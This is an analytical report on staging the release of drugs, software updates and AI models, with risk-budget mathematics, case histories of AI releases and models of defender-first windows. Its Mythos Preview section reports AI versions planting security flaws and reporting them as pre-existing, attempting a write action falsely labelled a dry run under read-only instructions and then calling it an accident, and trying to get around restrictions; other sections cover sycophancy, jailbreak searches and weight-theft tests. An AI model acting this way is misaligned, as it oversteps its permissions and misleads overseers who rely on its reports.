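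Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial of 2,586 patients. Forty-six patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 taking the placebo. Tens of millions of people had taken the drug by then.

The rates in that trial were 1.5 events per 100 patient-years with Vioxx and 0.78 with the placebo. If an earlier trial had given 1,000 such patients Vioxx for six months and another 1,000 a placebo, there would have been about seven or eight events with Vioxx and four with the placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference. The 3/n rule would not have helped, because it applies only when no events have occurred.

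The reaction to TGN1412 was much easier to recognise. All six men who received the drug fell ill, and neither of the two on the placebo did. Using a standard test, the Royal Statistical Society calculated a 3.6% probability of such a result by chance, which is fairly weak evidence. But nobody doubted the cause, because the reactions all came within hours and were of a kind that almost never happens to healthy people on a placebo. The cause would have been harder to identify if the delay had been longer or the illness more common.

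### Releasing software to a few users first

Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule for releasing an update in stages, while Google's app store lets them set their own. Companies usually choose the early users at random, so they can compare them with people still using the old version before expanding the release.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents a method for automatically setting the size of each expansion. The company chooses a *risk budget*, which is the most it is willing to lose during the release, and the largest chance it will accept of exceeding that budget. The loss could be in sales, visits or any other measure the company tracks. After each stage, the method updates its estimate of the loss per user and calculates the largest next group that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within the company's limit.

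Let M be the remaining budget, a the estimated loss per user and s the standard deviation of that estimate. If random differences between users average out, the largest group is roughly

M/(a + zs)

where z is higher when the company accepts less risk. With a 5% chance of exceeding the budget spread evenly over ten stages, each stage has a limit of about 0.5%, and z is about 2.57.

Under a risk budget, more uncertainty means a smaller step even if harm is proportional to use. The budget limits the chance of a large loss, and that chance rises with uncertainty even when the expected loss stays the same. Brainard's rule minimises the expected loss, so uncertainty shrinks the step only if harm grows faster than use.

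The figures in the table come from Li and colleagues' full formula, with settings like those in their simulations. The budget is 500 units. In each stage, 500 new users arrive, and at most half of them may receive the update. The company knows almost nothing about the update's effect at the start. The results of each stage are assumed to match the true effect exactly.

| Stage | New users with the update if it is harmless | New users with the update if each loses 1 unit |
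|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 206 | 139 |
| 3 | 250 | 139 |
| 4 | 250 | 35 |
| 5 | 250 | 9 |

The harmless update expands almost sixteenfold after the first stage, because even 13 users greatly reduce the uncertainty. By stage 5, the harmful update has almost stopped expanding and has lost the company 335 units. The company cannot observe what those users would have done without the update, so it can only estimate its losses. The method therefore keeps the rest of the budget in reserve.

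Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated releases for each of several kinds of data. In most cases, about 1.2% of releases exceeded the budget, well below the 5% allowed. The method failed when the update's effect kept getting worse, because the method assumes the next stage will resemble earlier ones. Saving some of the budget for later stages helped when an update started out harmful and then improved, as can happen when engineers fix problems during the release.

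They also compared the method with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users based on the real group averages. LinkedIn's staff had not set a budget, but their schedule was similar to one the method would produce with most of the budget reserved for after the fourth stage. A company could therefore use the method to work out how much risk its past releases implied.

### When the loss arrives late

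The method relies on the company seeing the results of one stage before it chooses the next. Suppose the harmful update in the table causes a loss of 1 unit per user, but no loss shows until the end of stage 4. The company would follow the schedule for a harmless update and give the harmful one to 719 people. It would lose 719 units, well over its budget of 500, before it saw any sign of harm.

Partial weights like those in cancer trials could slow the expansion. If the company counted each user from the first stage as a quarter of an observation, the second group would shrink from 206 people to about 107. But as in the cancer trials, the weights would still be too high for users whose harm could not have appeared yet. A company that expects delayed harm would have to wait longer or set a firm limit on the number of users.

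The method also assumes that one person's use does not affect anyone else. That is reasonable for a faulty payment button, but not for pricing software that raises prices across a whole town. Customers of businesses without the software could also pay higher prices, so comparing them with customers of businesses that use it would underestimate the harm.

### What a general-purpose technology lacks

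Medicine and software can use such specific rules because people in both fields know roughly what to measure, when to measure it and who can stop the release. The table compares these fields with a general-purpose technology, such as an AI model that people use for thousands of tasks.

| | First human drug trial | Software update | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Often hours to weeks, and partly predictable | Often minutes to days | Anything from minutes to decades |
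| Reversibility | Doctors can stop treatment but cannot take back a dose | The company can usually restore the old version | The developer can close a hosted service but cannot recall copied files or quickly undo people's dependence |
| Measurable outcome | Symptoms and test results for each person | A few measures, compared with a random control group | Many kinds of harm, some with no agreed measure |
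| Authority to stop | Researchers, the sponsor and the regulator | The company | Each developer can stop its own product, but often nobody can stop all of them |

Much of the difference between the two fields comes from how easily each can reverse a mistake. A software company can expand a release sixteenfold after 13 users because a bad update usually does little harm and is easy to remove. A drug trial starts with one person because nobody can take back a dose. Some AI updates are as easy to withdraw as other software, but withdrawing them does not reverse harm they have already done.

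The lack of a single outcome may be harder to overcome. Li and colleagues describe a version of their method that can track several measures and count the worst result against the budget. This version generally expands a release more slowly, and somebody still has to choose the measures in advance. A company that tracked crashes, complaints and fraud would miss a gradual loss of skills among its users, no matter how small its first stage was.

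The authority to stop a trial or release matters most once a warning appears. The British regulator suspended the TGN1412 trial the day after the infusions, and no other company was giving the same drug to the public. If an AI developer stops a release, its rivals may keep offering similar models, so the same harm may continue to spread.

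## How have AI developers staged their releases, and what did the stages show?

Drug trials hold each dose for a time that depends on how the drug behaves, but AI developers have held models back for a day to several months, usually for other reasons.

### GPT-2, four sizes in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that had learned to write by predicting the next word of web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious use and publishing a much smaller version instead. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI did not move from withholding the model to a "staged release" until May.

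OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages during 2019, each adding a larger model. The models had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Each was roughly two to three times the size of the one before, and the releases were about three months apart. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report on the process, describes the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

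OpenAI watched how people used the published models and gave four outside research groups access to the full-size one. The most useful result came from Cornell University researchers, who asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text. OpenAI reported in November that the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. The last doubling in size had added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI took this as a reason to publish the full-size model. Before each step, a planner needs this kind of evidence to estimate how much harm the next increase will add. The Cornell result came from testing the full-size model before its release and did not depend on public use of the smaller ones.

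Other results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine-written articles, about five out of six articles it flags will be by humans.

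OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. That was weak evidence about the largest model, because the company also expected more coherent text to make misuse more likely. The smaller models' text might not have been coherent enough to be useful for misuse.

OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, since anyone could copy the weights. But by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models, so the last step added little to what was already available. OpenAI still took that step on schedule, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. OpenAI gave no estimate in its announcements of how long misuse would take to appear.

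### A fast harm and a slow one

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let people query the model on the company's computers. It later called its approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a series of imperfect models so that the company can learn from their use while society gets used to them. Hosting the models also lets OpenAI roll back a release, which Gans's case for fast release requires.

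A developer can reverse a hosted release only while the model's weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before the planned release of its weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. The paper also notes that staged releases have no standard time frame, although research on social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

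On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. A longer trial that again measured whether users liked the update might not have revealed the problem, because people often like being flattered.

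Emotional reliance on a chatbot takes much longer to appear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, run by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

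Four weeks is short for such an effect. If dependence took a year on average to develop, with exponentially distributed delays, a four-week trial would reveal only about 7% of cases. The results came out more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Later evidence has not settled the matter. In November 2026, 404 Media reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, in which those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey cannot establish whether the loneliness or the AI use came first either.

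Rolling back a model also works less well against users' reliance on it than against its flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected to losing the old model that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

### One day of tests before internal use

In early 2026, Anthropic added a stage to its release of Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had previously been able to use a new model as soon as routine tests showed it was ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that this model's progress during training raised fears that it might damage the company's own systems, so the company kept it from general internal use for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen kinds of test. For example, the group replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent harmful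 goals, and Anthropic made the model available internally on 24 February.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. Some versions, asked to find security flaws in a program, inserted flaws and reported them as if they had already been there. Another had instructions only to read information, but tried to post a comment on a website with the command falsely labelled a dry run. When the system blocked the command, the model claimed it had been an accident.

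Such behaviour was too rare for one day of testing to detect reliably. Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. By the 3/n rule for rare harms, testers would need at least 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing an attempt to get around restrictions, and at least 1.5 million to have the same chance of seeing clear dishonesty.

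Extra time alone would not have been enough, because the tests could not reproduce the long working sessions in which the worst incidents occurred, and the small group of testers could not provide the variety of ordinary use. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a similar failure in an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved in long conversations that its developers evidently hadn't anticipated.

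Because the company controlled access, it could respond by changing the model's training. It judged the final version greatly improved but not completely free of the problem. It plans to repeat the 24-hour check for future models, with rehearsals and more realistic tests.

### What the restricted stage revealed

On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Willison (2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*) describes the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare, which makes this stage a defender-first window. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction.

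Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results six weeks later. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Fixing flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flagged about 6,200 flaws as serious. Security researchers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, some without a full check, and 75 of those had been patched. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

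Schneier, an outside expert, objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its figures. He also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says it withholds details because publishing a flaw before users have updated their software would help attackers. But delay in reporting flaws to maintainers has a drawback too. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to maintainers, and found 18 cases in which somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

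Of the AI releases in this section, this is the one where the developer had the best figures for calculating a holding time. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and industry convention gives users about 45 more days to install a patch before details become public, for a total of about 59 days. The restricted stage lasted 63 days, so even a flaw reported on the first day would barely have cleared this process before a similar model reached the public, and most flaws were reported later.

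Anthropic made general release depend on stronger safeguards against misuse, not on this calculation. If those safeguards hold, attackers cannot use the public model to exploit unpatched flaws, so the time it takes to patch them matters less. The backlog of unpatched flaws becomes dangerous again if the safeguards fail or another company releases a similar model without them.

### A general release and a recall

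The release of Claude Fable 5, reported on 9 June in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), extended these abilities from selected organisations to the general public. The step was much smaller in one respect, because separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at under 5%. Only organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

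Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic expected people to find some ways around the safeguards and relied on monitoring to catch them. The announcement also gave subscribers a timetable of free access until 22 June and paid access after that, but the timetable was meant to manage demand for computing power.

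The first stage ended after three days, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days later.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. A new classifier now blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

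Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that recalling models over such narrow findings would halt nearly all releases in the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but by its account, government researchers who tested both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

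The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours, but that there was no agreed rule for when to do so. By contrast, European guidance on first human drug trials specifies in advance which reactions must stop dosing. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, only after the recall. The proposed scale measures how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can discover it.

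### Permanent tiers and public weights

By November the restricted stage had become a permanent tier. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model, to vetted organisations on the same day. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams and life scientists can apply for the version with fewer safeguards, and that the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

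Mythos Preview gave defenders a nine-week head start over the public release of a similar model. Version 5.2 gives the public most of the model's abilities at once and sets no date for the rest, which is closer to what this report calls attenuation than to gradualism. This approach suits harms that depend on who the user is, because a delay would not change an attacker's intent. It does not reduce harms from ordinary use, for which the release is as large a step as before.

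The Chinese company Moonshot took the opposite course with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching the model on 23 October and making the weights public 12 days later, on 4 November. If a harm takes 90 days to appear on average, again with an exponential distribution, the chance of seeing it in those 12 days, before the release becomes irreversible, is only about one in eight.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to build protections into the model before release, because anyone running a copy can leave out separate classifiers. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its model's training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The safeguard therefore reversed less than a fifth of the increase over the predecessor. It also may not last, because people who have the weights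 can retrain the model, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2.

### Releasing the rules early

AI companies release imperfect products early and improve them quickly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that they should treat their safety commitments the same way, by publishing rough versions, trying them and revising them often.

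Regulators of nuclear power and drugs assess known dangers with established methods that took decades to develop. For AI, even a single risk such as help with biological weapons raises questions that nobody can answer well yet, including which steps a model could help with, how much, and for whom. Firm answers may not be possible until dangerous models exist, and by then the risk may already be serious. On this argument, waiting for mature science before adopting any rules would leave companies without rules when they most need them.

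Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses that the marriage gives him financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. His argument is still sound on its own terms, because a company can replace a poor rule next month, so an early attempt carries little risk and teaches the company something. The same reasoning supports releasing a model early only if the company can withdraw it and doing so stops the harm. Karnofsky also accepts that governments cannot revise laws as easily as companies revise policies, and suggests that legislators require published safety practices and outside audits but leave the details to companies.

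A rule that is constantly revised may not bind anybody, because a company that finds a commitment inconvenient can loosen it and describe the change as learning. Karnofsky responds to this problem by proposing to judge companies on how often they revise their rules and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open. Anthropic has been active by that standard, releasing a third version of its policy in February 2026 and a smaller update in April. But its most important decision that spring, to keep Mythos Preview from the public, came from the company's judgement and not from the policy.

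### Keeping the strongest models inside

A developer can also stop at the internal stage. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

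Internal use has advantages as a stage. The company knows every user, can monitor what the model does and can shut it off. Internal use also keeps the model away from criminals, as long as nobody steals the weights.

Anthropic replied to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's serious incidents happened before any outsider had access, which supports this claim. An internal model may have few users but a lot of power, because staff connect it to the company's code and computers and let it work for hours. Outside researchers cannot study it, and harms that depend on the public's behaviour stay hidden. Internal use is therefore a release to a small group with unusual access, and it needs its own tests and limits.

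Holding models back also makes the next public step larger. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. A company that keeps two generations internal and then releases the third increases the capability available to the public eightfold in one step, instead of doubling it three times. That may still be the right choice if the two withheld models were too dangerous to release, but the public will have learned nothing from them. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

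### How closely practice follows theory

The table compares how long the stages lasted and what brought each one to an end.

| Stage | Holding time | What ended it | Could the developer reverse the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, each size before the next | About 3 months | A planned schedule, with checks on misuse | No |
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Users' complaints | The next step was itself a rollback |
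| Mythos Preview, tests before internal use | 24 hours | No sign of harmful goals | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, internal use only | 6 weeks | A decision to help defenders first | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, selected partners | 9 weeks | New safeguards | Yes, for access |
| Fable 5, first release | 3 days | A government order | The next step was itself a rollback |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, before public weights | 12 days | Publication of the weights | No |

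Developers have followed part of the theory. Anthropic gave the most dangerous abilities to a few users first and used what it learned at each stage to change the next. OpenAI said in August 2019 that misuse or a partner's findings could stop the final GPT-2 release, so its schedule depended on evidence.

AI developers have done much less to match the length of each stage to the time harms take to appear. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained the length of these stages by estimating that delay. As Landolt and colleagues observed, the companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds instead. Such thresholds are reasonable for dangerous abilities that testers can find before release, but a capability test cannot show how long to wait for a harm that develops through use. An adaptive speed limit would need that information, and someone other than the developer would have to set the limit.

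One defence of current practice is that people adopt AI slowly, whatever developers do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay reports that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. It also says that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of trials. Slow adoption makes up for some of the gradualism missing from companies' releases, at least for harms that grow as people come to depend on AI. It offers little protection against misuse, since an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out.

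Frequent new versions make slow harms even harder to detect. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, then 5.1, and 5.2 in November, an average of 11 weeks between versions. Any harm that takes longer than that to appear will show up after many users have moved to the next version, and researchers will struggle to tell which version caused it.

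## What does slow release cost when benefits are lost and rivals do not wait?

While a planner waits, people who would have benefited from the technology go without it, and rivals or attackers can use the time to catch up. The lost benefit is modest for most products, but it may outweigh a large risk when the technology could save many lives.

### Deaths during the wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying AI that far exceeds human abilities could let people die whom it would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence under human control could cure disease and reverse ageing. Building it would then be like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view.

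Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Compared with never launching, launching would raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The planner can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting lowers the risk by rP a year. But people die at the rate m₀ in the meantime, and lose their chance of a much longer life. The best time to launch is when the two balance:

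rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁, or P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The starting risk affects how long the planner waits, but not the risk at which the planner should stop waiting.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
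| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When research is very slow, waiting buys little safety. When it is very fast, the planner soon has enough. The longest waits come from a high starting risk and slow but useful progress. (For a risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

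Death rates affect how long to wait as much as research does. With a risk of 50% and research progress of 10% a year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. An effective anti-ageing treatment that arrived before the launch would justify a much longer wait.

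### Develop quickly, then pause

Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. In the first, before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, after it exists but before its general deployment, they can test the superintelligence itself and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that.

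In one scenario, the system already exists, and the best pause before launch is 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5% and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. The assumed rate of progress drops at exactly these points, so the short pauses follow almost directly from Bostrom's guesses about how long the fast progress lasts. If the risk starts at 50%, a planner who takes the best pause would still launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone.

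Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, development would normally take ten years and the starting risk is 50%. A planner who could speed up development should skip all ten years and then pause for 1.3 years.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) partly supports pausing late. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and later findings have less time to go out of date as models improve. But a developer who waits for those gains has less protection against earlier dangers.

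Bostrom also considers a planner who does not know the risk and tests the system as safety work proceeds. Each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk, so the tests soon reveal a 95% risk but do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Instead of fixing a launch date in advance, the planner does best to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit also changes with the evidence.

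### Whose lives count?

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to leaving out future generations, especially since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder that shows how much this choice matters. In that model, only humanity's survival counts, so ordinary deaths no longer count as a harm of waiting, and the only risk in waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first.

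If that danger is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the planner should launch when the AI risk falls below 1%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years when only people now alive count. Bostrom's main adjustments to the 9.4-year wait, for discounting the future, a better quality of life after launch and risk aversion, keep it between about 7 and 11 years.

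Häggström also objects that the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström would require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent and accuses him of making bold claims that he can later play down as "just a calculation".

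Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the discussion below an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible view and so deserves separate study, but he does not claim that it is correct. He adds that people care about their children, which favours waiting, but also about their parents, which favours speed. In his view, working out what a patient could gain from surgery does not take the decision away from the patient.

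The last reply is fair, but it does not answer Häggström's question about consent. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

Another critic in that discussion argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. The simplest version of Bostrom's model would rule out most such gambles because it requires at least a 3% chance of success, though that threshold is still very low.

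The bar is so low partly because, in the model, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. In Bostrom's later models, people value extra years less as their lives get longer, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26. If we treat both lifespans as certain, that lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. A coefficient of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. Anyone who uses the model therefore has to defend their choice of coefficient as well as the decision to count only people now alive.

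### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model?

Withholding an AI model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a state agency or organised criminal group may be able to steal a model, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Many defenders, such as small organisations with little money, lack those options. A restriction can therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

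In the paper's illustrative example, capable attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, or after about 13 months on average, and ordinary defenders at 0.7 a year, or after about 17 months. A year into the restriction, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. An immediate public release would have raised the chance of access to 100% for both, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

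If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, release helps attackers more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have few skills and almost no substitutes, so restriction is most effective against them, and public release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model.

An incident in July 2026 showed how safeguards can delay a defender. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model with public weights that they ran themselves. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how often safeguards block legitimate defenders.

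*Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent control in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control, for example, was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. The results show which quantities a developer should measure before deciding, but not that one policy is best for every model.

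### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window protects people only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window ends. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate of d a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of a, and the window lasts T years. The chance density of defenders finishing at time t is de^(−dt), and the chance that attackers still have nothing is e^(−at). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives the chance of success:

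d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)T))

With d at 2, a at 0.95 and a six-month window, this is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52%.

| Length of window | Defenders 2 a year, attackers 0.95 | Defenders 4 a year, attackers 0.95 | Defenders 2 a year, attackers 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 57% | 26% |
| 6 months | 52% | 74% | 32% |
| 12 months | 64% | 80% | 33% |
| No limit | 68% | 81% | 33% |

Doubling the six-month window raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it by 22. Paying people to write and install patches may therefore achieve more than extra months of secrecy. If attackers need only three months on average, as in the last column, defenders have at most a one-in-three chance, however long the window is.

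*Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that, in cybersecurity tests, the best models with public weights now match closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If attackers took 5.5 months on average to find a substitute and defenders took six months on average to prepare, a six-month window would let defenders prepare in time 42% of the time. The real figure could be lower if attackers steal a model sooner, or higher if they take months to put a public one to use.

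The formula also describes a single defender, so it does not show that a window can work for every selected partner and still do nothing for organisations outside the programme. The paper therefore recommends tying the end of a window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of important systems they cover.

### Why the gap matters more than the level

Landolt and colleagues model the same race one step at a time. The defender has to find a flaw, build a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and the AI model it uses determines the chance of success. A step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average.

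The table adds up the average times from the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models, leaving out attacks that work backwards from patches.

| Models in use | Attacker ready to strike | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

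Giving the stronger model to both sides speeds up both, but the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. If only the defender gets it, the patch arrives before the attack. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level they share.

The full model includes attackers working backwards from patches to find flaws, and a nine-week period in which users gradually install the patches. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. One unit of welfare is the damage an attacker does by exploiting a completely unpatched flaw for a week.

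For Mythos Preview, the model's recommended head start for defenders is 24 weeks, while Anthropic's actual window was nine. Compared with immediate public release, the 24-week head start lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, or about a quarter.

The 168-day figure is much less certain than the case for some head start. It assumes two flaws; with one, the best window is 12 weeks. It also assumes a loss of 0.05 units for each week of withholding, a value that Landolt and colleagues picked from a range because no public data exist. Finally, it assumes that attackers have only the older AI model until the window ends. If they found substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, they would have a 35% chance of finding one within 168 days.

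The estimates of what each model can do are weaker still. Nobody has measured how often a model completes one of these steps in a week. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to play five security experts, gave all five the same test results and developers' reports, and averaged their answers. The five answers differed somewhat. When the researchers varied their estimates by that much, a head start remained the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95% of trials.

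That 95% is weak evidence that the estimates are right. One model played all five roles and was given the same evidence each time, so the roles are likely to share mistakes that agreement between them cannot reveal. Human experts would also have been guessing, but some might have drawn on experience that the test results don't capture. Records of how long real defenders and attackers take with each model would be better evidence than guesses from the model or from experts.

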